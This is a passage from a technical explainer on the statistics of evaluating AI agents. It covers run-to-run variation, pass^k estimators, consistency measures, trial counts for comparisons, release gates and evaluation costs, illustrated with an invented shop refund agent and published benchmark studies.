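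Even at temperature 0, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, because the scores it gives to possible next tokens vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each score depends on a huge number of such sums. A provider's servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chips divide up the sums. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, batch size and the scheduling of work on the chips among the causes of variation at temperature 0. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

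The shop cannot control how busy its provider's servers are, and it may not be able to choose the temperature either. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave the reasoning models in their study at the providers' default settings.

The rest of the system also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) mentions slow or unstable tools, rate limits, retries, timeouts and loose scoring rules. Suppose the shop's payment tool usually answers within two seconds but occasionally exceeds the scaffold's time limit. The agent then reads an error instead of a confirmation and has to decide whether to try again. In the paper's own tests, any question that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow server could turn a correct answer into a failure.

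An agent that reads live data may also find different data in each trial, which the shop prevents by resetting its database. It can't reset the simulated customer, whose first message may differ between trials before the agent has made any choice. An LLM judge can add variation by giving different verdicts on the same trajectory, and tight limits on computing power can end some trials early, as Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench.

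### Ten full passes of the same benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the combined effect for coding agents. The study ran three models in two scaffolds each, both at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers suggest. Each of the 12 configurations ran ten times on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials.

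The models were Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it fine-tuned for programming; and Devstral-2, a larger programming model from Mistral. The two scaffolds were nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal design, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. The table shows the average score over ten passes, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
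|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its suggested temperature. A team that ran an old and a new version once each could therefore report a five-point gain even if the new version were no better.

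Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and fell in none, but ten passes give such an imprecise estimate of it that the rises may be due to chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. A company that lowers the temperature only for its tests may therefore measure a worse agent than the one its customers use, with no gain in precision.

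Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of trajectories for the same problem to find the first token at which they differed. The median pair diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair diverged at token 5 at the suggested temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature only delayed the divergence.

One of their examples is a request to change Paginator, the part of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages, so that programmers can loop over the pages directly. Two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched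 the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

The example shows how far two trials can diverge after a trivial difference in wording. It doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure, because the first agent had found the right file and could still have put the code in the right place. Nearly all pairs of trajectories diverge early, even when both succeed.

All three models have openly available weights, and none is close to the best current models, so the exact figures will not apply to those. A model near the top score of 93.9% must vary less, since there are few problems it could solve in one trial and fail in another. If its trials are independent, the standard deviation of a full pass can't exceed 1.1 points. Both scaffolds also kept the whole conversation in the model's input. Many production scaffolds summarise older parts of it, and this study doesn't show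 whether that adds variation.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also show how often the agent would succeed at least once, or every time, in *k* attempts. Cubing a task's observed success rate tends to overestimate pass^3, the chance that the agent succeeds in all three of three attempts. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, its true pass^3 is 12.5%. Cubing the rate observed in five trials would give 20% on average, because lucky samples raise the cube by more than unlucky ones lower it.

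Bjarnason and colleagues use estimators without this bias. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *m* trials of a task, then:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose the refund agent handles the jacket correctly in four of five trials. There are ten ways to choose three of the five trials, and four of them contain only successes, so the task's estimated pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would have given 51%. Since only one trial failed, any three trials include at least one success, and the estimated pass@3 is 100%. Both formulas need at least *k* trials of each task.

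Averaging over tasks has to be the last step. As an invented example, suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on 25 of the shop's 50 tasks and a 50% chance on the other 25.

| | 25 easier tasks | 25 harder tasks | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| pass^3 | 0.9³ = 72.9% | 0.5³ = 12.5% | 42.7% |
| pass@3 | 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% | 93.7% |

Cubing the overall 70% gives 34.3%, which is how often the agent would satisfy all three customers if their requests were unrelated and drawn at random from the same mix. If all three had the same request, such as help with a broken zip, the agent would satisfy them all 42.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of request.

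The difference is much larger for real agents. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench problems per trial at its suggested temperature. It would have solved only 0.5% of them five times in a row if they had all been equally hard for it. Its actual pass^5 was 15.5%, because it solved some problems almost every time. Its pass@5 was 52.9%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass^5 of 49.1% and a pass@5 of 76.2%, so it could solve more than a quarter of the problems sometimes but not dependably.

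The invented success rates also show how much the shop's overall score will move. The variance of a single pass or fail is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the easier tasks and 0.25 for the harder ones, or 0.17 on average. The standard deviation of a full pass over *N* tasks is then:

√(0.17 / *N*) = √(0.17 / 50) ≈ 5.8 points

About 94% of full passes would score between 60% and 80%, and the best and worst of ten passes would typically differ by about 18 points. With 500 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be 1.8 points, close to the figures for SWE-bench. A company with a small set of tasks should therefore expect its scores to vary far more from pass to pass than Bjarnason and colleagues saw.

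The formula assumes that trials are independent. If the scores of several full passes vary much more than the formula predicts, something is probably affecting whole passes at once, such as a temporary slowdown at the model provider or a change in the data.

### Hard tasks and inconsistent agents

An agent can average 70% by always passing the same 35 of the 50 tasks and always failing the other 15, or by having a 70% chance of passing each task. The first agent needs fixes for the tasks it fails, where it may lack a tool or a rule. The second can do every task, but not reliably, and the shop can learn most by comparing a passed trial with a failed trial of the same task.

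The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) places an agent between these extremes. Medical researchers and psychologists use it to find out whether repeated measurements agree, and Mustahsan and colleagues propose it for agents:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The agent's success rate is 20 points above the 70% average on the shop's easier tasks and 20 points below it on the harder ones, so the variance between tasks is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within tasks is 0.17, as above. The ICC is therefore 0.04 / 0.21, or about 0.19. This means 19% of the variation in single results comes from some tasks being harder than others, and 81% comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. Two trials of the same task would disagree 34% of the time, which is twice the variance within tasks.

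To estimate the ICC from real trials, the shop has to allow for luck in each task's observed success rate, which makes tasks look more different than they are. With five trials, the observed variance between tasks would be about 0.04 + 0.17/5 = 0.074, and the ICC would come out at 0.30 instead of 0.19. The shop can subtract the extra term. It can also use pass^2, the chance that two trials both succeed, which is 53% in this example:

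ICC = (pass^2 − pass@1²) / (pass@1 × (1 − pass@1)) = (0.53 − 0.49) / 0.21 ≈ 0.19

Mustahsan and colleagues' formula does not remove the variation due to chance. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, their estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64.

With 64 trials of every question, random variation between trials has little effect on the results. The main GAIA results compare GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last two columns are calculated from the published variances.

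| GAIA questions | Accuracy, GPT-4o → GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Two trials disagree, GPT-4o | Two trials disagree, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 22.7% → 62.3% | 0.56 → 0.77 | 16% | 11% |
| Level 2 | 23.2% → 54.2% | 0.66 → 0.75 | 12% | 13% |
| Level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% → 44.2% | 0.30 → 0.63 | 9% | 19% |

On the hardest questions, two trials of GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two trials of GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 had the higher ICC. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it consistently failed nearly all the questions, which left little variance between them. The ICC rose because GPT-5 could answer some of the questions and not others. Mustahsan and colleagues instead interpret the rise as a sign that GPT-5 had become more consistent as well as more capable.

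They also tested eight models on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose answers require facts from several documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (77.3%) and the lowest ICC (0.50), while GPT-4o with search had an accuracy of 63.5% and an ICC of 0.74. GPT-5 was somewhat less consistent this time, with two trials of the same question disagreeing 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. But its ICC was lower mainly because the questions differed less in difficulty for the stronger model.

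This makes it hard to accept the advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. Suppose one refund agent always passes the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of passing each task. The first has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0, yet the second has both the higher average pass rate and the higher pass^3, 72.9% compared with 70%. The ICC is useful for deciding what kind of repair an agent needs, but the shop should compare agents by pass^k.

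Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, also use the ICC, but to measure the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between configurations of the same task. Their coding agents had to find and run published scientific models, for instance to estimate a galaxy's redshift. For each of four tasks they tried 432 configurations, which varied the instructions, the handling of reasoning, the request to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the model. They ran five trials of each configuration, mostly with Qwen3.5 models.

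On the three tasks where Wiedmann and colleagues could compare scores this way, differences between configurations accounted for 39.4% of the variation across all completed trials and 46.1% across those that made a genuine attempt. More than half of the variation came from repeating the same configuration, so someone who tries two settings once each will often pick the worse one. Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that about five trials per configuration are needed.

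In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some trials but not in others. The time limits of 5 to 20 minutes probably contribute a lot to this, since a slightly slower trial can run out of time. Better instructions helped more than anything else in the main experiments. On the galaxy task, every completed trial with a full recipe matched the published model's score, while around 90% of completed trials without guidance did no better than a trivial answer. A shop whose agent sometimes refunds the list price might likewise get more consistent results from a precise instruction about vouchers than from a larger model.

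The shop can also measure how much of the variation within tasks comes from its LLM judge by having the judge grade the same trajectories twice. If the two verdicts differ on 4% of trajectories, and two trials of the same task get different verdicts 34% of the time, the judge's inconsistency accounts for about an eighth of the variation (4/34). The rest comes from the agent, the simulated user and the tools. Regrading can't reveal errors that the judge makes both times.

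### Consistency of outcomes, paths and costs

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency more broadly, in a study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used GAIA and the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that Amazon's audit had not flagged. Their measure for outcomes is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five trials, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. In theory a task with a 50% success rate scores 0, but five trials can never split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance, so its expected score is 0.2. With three trials it would be 0.33. Scores from different numbers of trials are therefore not comparable unless the shop corrects for this, which it can do with the unbiased estimates of pass@1 and pass^2:

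corrected outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2)

For the shop's 50 tasks this gives 1 − 4 × (0.70 − 0.53) = 0.32, while the uncorrected formula would give about 0.46 from five trials. The formula in the first version of the paper was worse, because it gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, explains the error and credits four readers with finding it.

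There are two measures for the agent's path. One compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical mixes of actions and 1 for mixes with nothing in common:

distribution consistency = 1 − average JSD between pairs of trials

The other compares the order of the actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one:

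sequence consistency = 1 − average (edits / length of longer sequence)

Suppose that in one trial the refund agent finds the order, reads the policy, checks the payment, refunds the money and closes the ticket, and in another it does the same things but reads the policy first. The mix of actions is identical, so distribution consistency is 1. Turning one five-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so sequence consistency is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

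For resources such as time, cost and number of calls, the measure starts from the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

If the cost of a refund conversation varies by 20% in this sense and its duration by 30%, the average is 25% and resource consistency is 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues recommend calculating it only from successful trials, because an agent that gives up early costs less without completing the task.

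According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, consistency in the mix of actions across trials (distribution consistency) ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 on GAIA, while consistency in their order (sequence consistency) ranged from 0.53 to 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary their order. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because trials with the same sequence of actions must have the same mix, but trials with the same mix can differ in order. Token use and cost also varied a lot on GAIA, which makes it harder for a company to budget for open-ended work.

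### Whether newer models are more consistent

The study's main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Its reliability score averages consistency, robustness to disturbances, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The comparison partly reflects how the reliability score works. Across the 15 models on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the weakest agent gets 0.69, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when something goes wrong. A score that starts this high will nearly always rise more slowly than accuracy. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) has the same outcome consistency as one that is 79.2% accurate.

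Individual results are easier to interpret. The table uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with the same result every time | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 of 26 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 of 26 | 0.872 |
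| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 of 26 | 1.000 |

The fourth column is calculated from the published scores, which exactly fit three trials of each task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5 is far more accurate than GPT-5.2, but it gave the same result every time on only one more task. That supports the claim that consistency has improved slowly, though with 26 tasks a difference of one or two means little. The fourth column doesn't show the change that matters to a customer, because it counts consistent failures and consistent successes together. Claude 3 Haiku's consistent tasks must be mostly failures, and GPT-5.5's mostly successes.

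Prompt robustness measures whether different wording changes the result. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task's instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, then divided accuracy on the rewritten tasks by accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy. Most models performed well despite failing tools and rearranged data, but their sensitivity to wording varied considerably.

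The measure has two weaknesses. An agent that rarely succeeds can easily score 1, as Claude 3 Haiku did. Because of the maximum, chance gains don't offset chance losses, so even an agent unaffected by wording will average slightly below 1. The shop should still copy the test, because its customers won't all describe a broken zip in the same words. The shop can write several versions of each customer's brief and report the success rates on the original and rewritten briefs side by side.

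Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another likely reason is that weak models fail consistently.

In late November 2026 the tracker still covered only the paper's 15 models, the newest of which, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May. It therefore doesn't show whether later models are more consistent, and a company that uses one will have to measure this itself.

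### When different paths do no harm

The shop need not worry if the agent takes a different path in each trial, as long as the customer always gets the right refund, the agent follows every compulsory rule, and the cost stays within budget. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with several approaches may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they suggest leaving path consistency out of the overall score where flexibility is welcome. Even varied outcomes are an advantage in a brainstorming tool. They also help a programmer who can test DeepSWE-preview's five attempts and keep one that passes.

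Variation in the agent's path matters when someone has to audit its work, because a reviewer can check a familiar sequence of steps faster than a new one. It also matters when some paths fail more often than others. The shop can then test an instruction that tells the agent to take a more successful path.

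## Deciding whether a change made the agent better

Suppose the shop adds such an instruction and runs its 50 tasks once with each version of the agent. The old version passes 35 tasks and the new one passes 38. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still pass at least three more tasks than the old one about 27% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence that the instruction helped.

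*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a case in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks. A lead of 0.300 on a single task accounted for all of it. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The lead on the single task disappeared, because it had come from one unusually bad attempt by the trailing configuration.

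### Better on these tasks, or on new ones

The shop may want to know whether the new version does better on the 50 tasks in its test set or whether it will do better on the requests customers send next month, and the two answers can differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that each answer a given question the same way every time. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions. On a different 100, either score could easily move by five, so a lead of two is no reason to expect the second model to score higher again.

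A score therefore varies for two reasons: the agent behaves differently in each trial, and the test contains these tasks and not others. For *n* tasks with *m* trials each, the variance of the average score is:

(between-task variance + average within-task variance / *m*) / *n*

The shop's invented success rates gave a between-task variance of 0.04 and an average within-task variance of 0.17. The standard error, which is the square root of the formula, is 6.5 points with one trial per task and 3.8 points with five. With unlimited trials it would still be 2.8 points, because more trials don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. To halve that minimum, the shop would have to write 150 more tasks.

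The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of customers' requests. If the shop took half of its tasks from known failures, only the other 25 are a random sample, and the floor for those 25 is 4 points.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a case in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between trials but triples the variance between questions, which repeating trials can't reduce.

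### How many trials a comparison needs

When both versions attempt the same tasks and the shop asks only about those tasks, the between-task variance drops out. The number of trials then depends on the size of the gain the shop wants to detect:

trials per task for each version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × within-task variance / (number of tasks × gain²)

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so two equally good versions would appear to differ in 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real gain of the chosen size 80% of the time. The formula assumes that both versions have the same within-task variance.

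The last column of the table is for the second question, about new tasks. A change usually helps the agent more on some tasks than on others, and Miller's version of the formula adds the variance of those gains. The column uses an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the two versions' success rates on the tasks, which makes this variance 0.016.

| True gain | Trials per task for each version, same 50 tasks | Total trials | Trials per task for each version, new tasks of the same kind |
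|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 10 points | 6 | 600 | 8 |
| 5 points | 22 | 2,200 | No number is quite enough |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many trials. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks is therefore compatible with the advice of Bjarnason and colleagues to repeat every evaluation many times. Two trials per task will usually reveal the large gains made early in development. Once the obvious faults are fixed, the remaining changes may each add five points or less, and detecting one takes 2,200 trials on the same 50 tasks.

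A better agent's results also vary less, which slightly reduces the number of trials needed. An agent that passes 95% of its trials has a within-task variance of at most 0.05, so the shop could detect an improvement from 92% to 97% with at most seven trials per task for each version.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes nine full passes of each agent, or 9,000 trials across both agents. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 passes of each, or 36,000 trials. These figures use a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments. Detecting a 1-point gain would take eight passes for the steadiest configuration and 51 for the least steady.

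These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks. Wang considers it a mistake to publish error bars based only on repeated runs, since most people care about the ability a score is meant to measure, not the particular questions. A company can reasonably care about both. If the shop has a list of past failures that must never return, it wants to know how the agent does on exactly those tasks. To forecast how customers will fare, it also has to account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

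If the result has to hold for new tasks, adding tasks helps more than adding trials per task. Detecting a 5-point gain would take 264 tasks with five trials each, or 2,640 trials across the two versions. With one trial per task, it would take 1,118 tasks but only 2,236 trials. Someone has to write and check every task, though, so a small company will usually use fewer tasks with more trials each and accept that it can't detect small gains.

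Too few trials also inflate the gains the shop detects. With five trials per task, a true gain of 5 points reaches significance only about 27% of the time. The observed gain must be at least 7.2 points to be significant, so every significant gain overstates the improvement. Jarmak recommends deciding in advance the smallest gain that would justify the change, then checking whether the planned test could detect it. If it could not, finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that the versions are equal.

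### Comparing the versions task by task

The simplest way to compare two versions is to calculate an average score and a standard error for each. This wastes information, because both versions find the same tasks hard. A paired analysis takes the difference between the two success rates on each task, averages the differences, and calculates the standard error from their spread:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of tasks)

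Suppose the new refund agent scores 10 points higher over five trials per task, and the success rates again have a correlation of 0.8. An unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 5.4 points and a confidence interval from about −1 to 21, which includes zero. A paired analysis of the same trials gives a standard error of 4.1 points and an interval from 2 to 18, which excludes zero, so the shop can conclude that the new version would probably do better on new requests too.

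Pairing helps less when each task has only one trial, because chance variation then obscures most of the similarity between the versions. In that case, pairing would reduce the shop's standard error only from 9.2 to 8.4 points. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points for statistical significance. Either pairing or averaging over many answers would reduce this to 8 points, and doing both would reduce it to between 2 and 4.

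Wang finds that in most paired comparisons of language models, variation between answers to the same question is larger than variation from the choice of questions. Repeating trials is therefore usually worthwhile, at least until the variation between answers becomes the smaller of the two. In one example, Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, while a paired analysis showed a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 standard errors.

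The paired differences are also worth reading one by one, because a net gain of two tasks could mean that the change fixed two and broke none, or fixed eight and broke six. In the second case, the shop would want to look at the six broken tasks before releasing anything.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The formulas so far treat each task as a separate piece of evidence. If the shop writes ten situations and words each in five ways, it has 50 tasks, but an agent that misunderstands the rule on vouchers may fail all five versions of the voucher task. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. For clusters of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of:

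√(1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters)

With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.7 times as large as for 50 unrelated tasks. Miller measured the effect on two public tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was almost twice as large.

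The usual remedy is to treat each cluster as a single unit. The shop can average the scores for the five wordings of each situation and analyse the ten averages, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole situations, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions.

Repeated trials of one task also form a cluster. According to the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, counting them as independent makes the standard error too small. If the shop treated 250 trials of 50 tasks as 250 separate tasks, it would get a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 3.8. Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

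### Checking the results more than once

If engineers test for significance after each of five full passes and stop as soon as the new version appears better or worse, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Trying many changes at once also raises this chance. Among ten new prompts that make no difference, the chance that at least one appears to have a significant effect is about 40% if the comparisons are independent.

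The simplest solution is to choose the number of trials beforehand and test once at the end. A team that wants to check the results five times can use a 1% significance level each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. A team that has tried ten prompts can correct for multiple comparisons, which *evalci* does automatically, or rerun the best-scoring prompt and count only the new trials. Rerunning also removes the upward bias from picking the highest score.

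Sequential tests adjust the threshold each time the results are checked, which gives users more flexibility about when to stop. They need fewer trials when the difference is large, but *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point can vary between evaluations and that users still have to decide how large a difference matters.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior estimate and updates it with each result. On this view, the conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so it remains valid regardless of why the team stopped. The approach doesn't limit false alarms to a fixed rate, which may matter to a company that releases a new version every week. The paper's stopping rule avoids most of this problem by ending the evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, whichever version is ahead. The rule requires a random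 order of tasks and a model that doesn't change during the evaluation. If the shop ran its easy tasks first and stopped early, the result would overstate the agent's performance.

### Setting a release gate

A release gate is an automatic check that a new version must pass before customers can use it. If the gate required the new version to score at least as high as the old one, and each was run once on the full evaluation, it would block an equally good version about 45% of the time. Engineers would soon learn to rerun the check until the new version passed.

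The gate therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest loss the shop would accept in exchange for the new version's other benefits, such as a lower price. The new version passes if the evidence rules out a loss larger than that. Suppose the shop runs five trials per task with each version and sets the tolerance at 10 points. The standard error of the difference on these tasks is 3.7 points, so the new version passes if its score is no more than about 4 points below the old one's. An equally good version passes 86% of the time, and one that is truly 10 points worse passes 5% of the time.

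The shop has to choose the tolerance and the number of trials together. With a tighter tolerance of 5 points and the same number of trials, an equally good version would pass only 39% of the time, because it would have to score about a point higher than the old one. To let equally good versions through 80% of the time at that tolerance, the shop would need 17 trials per task.

Some results won't clearly show whether the new version is better or worse. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that can promote the new version, hold it, or roll it back. The shop could run more trials for any version on hold, if it planned in advance to check the results again. It should also compare the old version with itself now and then. If these comparisons often show a difference, the estimated standard error is too small or something in the test environment is changing.

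Losses within the tolerance can add up over time. Five releases that each lose 3 points would each have a good chance of passing, and the agent would end up 15 points worse. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference version, as well as with its immediate predecessor, prevents this.

### Failures that must almost never happen

An average score is of little use for failures such as sending a refund to an impostor, where even one case in a thousand may be too many. Most evaluations will show no such failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

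After 250 trials without a wrongful refund, the shop can say only that the rate is probably below 1.2%. At an invented volume of 2,000 requests a month, that would allow up to 24 wrongful refunds a month. To lower this bound to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 trials without a wrongful refund. A single failure in 250 trials would raise the bound to 1.9%. If the grader catches only half of these failures, each bound doubles.

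Independence matters here because five trials of each of 50 tasks are not the same as 250 different requests. Suppose 1 in 25 requests is of a kind that always leads the agent to refund the wrong person. There is a 13% chance that the shop's 50 tasks include no request of that kind, and then repeating them will never reveal the fault. In the worst case, the shop should count tasks instead of trials, which gives a bound of 6%.

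Testing the dangerous situation directly takes far fewer trials. If one customer in a hundred is an impostor, then 300 trials with varied impostors and no wrongful refunds show that the agent probably pays fewer than 1% of impostors, or fewer than one customer in 10,000 overall. Showing the same with ordinary customers would take 30,000 trials. The estimate depends on how well the shop knows impostors' behavior, so a payment tool that refuses refunds without an identity check is still better protection.

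### What the trials cost

The cost of running an evaluation varies so much that a company has to measure its own. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) put the cost of one full pass of τ-bench Airline at $0.31 to $180, depending on the model and scaffold. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so each trial cost between less than a cent and $3.60. If trials of the refund agent cost about the same, the 2,200 needed to detect a 5-point gain would cost between $14 and $7,900. At the upper end, the shop might decide that detecting a gain that small isn't worth the money.

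Programming tasks are longer and cost more on average. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the measured costs of three frontier models as of June 2026. One pass of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, or roughly $1.40 to $1.90 per task. At those prices, the 72 passes that Bjarnason and colleagues require for a 1-point difference between two agents would cost $51,000 to $67,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials across nine benchmarks, and Hugging Face estimates that repeating everything eight times would bring the total to $320,000.

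The price per token doesn't reliably predict the cost of a trial. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), 156 trials of Terminal-Bench tasks cost about $115 in total. The median cost per trial ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 across the models compared, and the model with the most expensive tokens had the cheapest trials, presumably because it used far fewer tokens. Higher spending doesn't guarantee better results either. Hugging Face cites two web-browsing agents, one that cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy and another that cost $171 and reached 42%. The shop should record each version's cost next to its score, since a cheaper agent with the same success rate is also an improvement.

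Ending trials early can save money. *EarlyEval* trains two small classifiers on past trajectories, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, and stops a trial as soon as either is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26%, and the predicted outcomes were 89% to 97% accurate. The method needs a large stock of labelled trajectories, which a new evaluation doesn't have. It is also risky for agents that spend money, because a trial that ends right after the correct refund can't show whether the agent would have issued a second one.

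### Running only part of the test set

A company with hundreds of tasks can also run only some of them. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested ways to do this on a Meta agent that answers employees' questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its main test set has 519 questions, and a full evaluation takes about three hours. She and Lin used the results of 574 evaluations from 52 days of development. They set up each method on the first 287, then used the other 287 to check how closely the results on part of the questions matched the score on all of them.

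The simplest method was a random sample. Another reused old verdicts for questions that the agent had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week, and ran only the rest. The other methods relied on item response theory, which designers of school and university tests developed to compare people who have answered different questions. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each version of the agent an ability and each question a difficulty:

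probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A version with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. Past results show which questions are hard, and the model estimates all the difficulties and abilities together.

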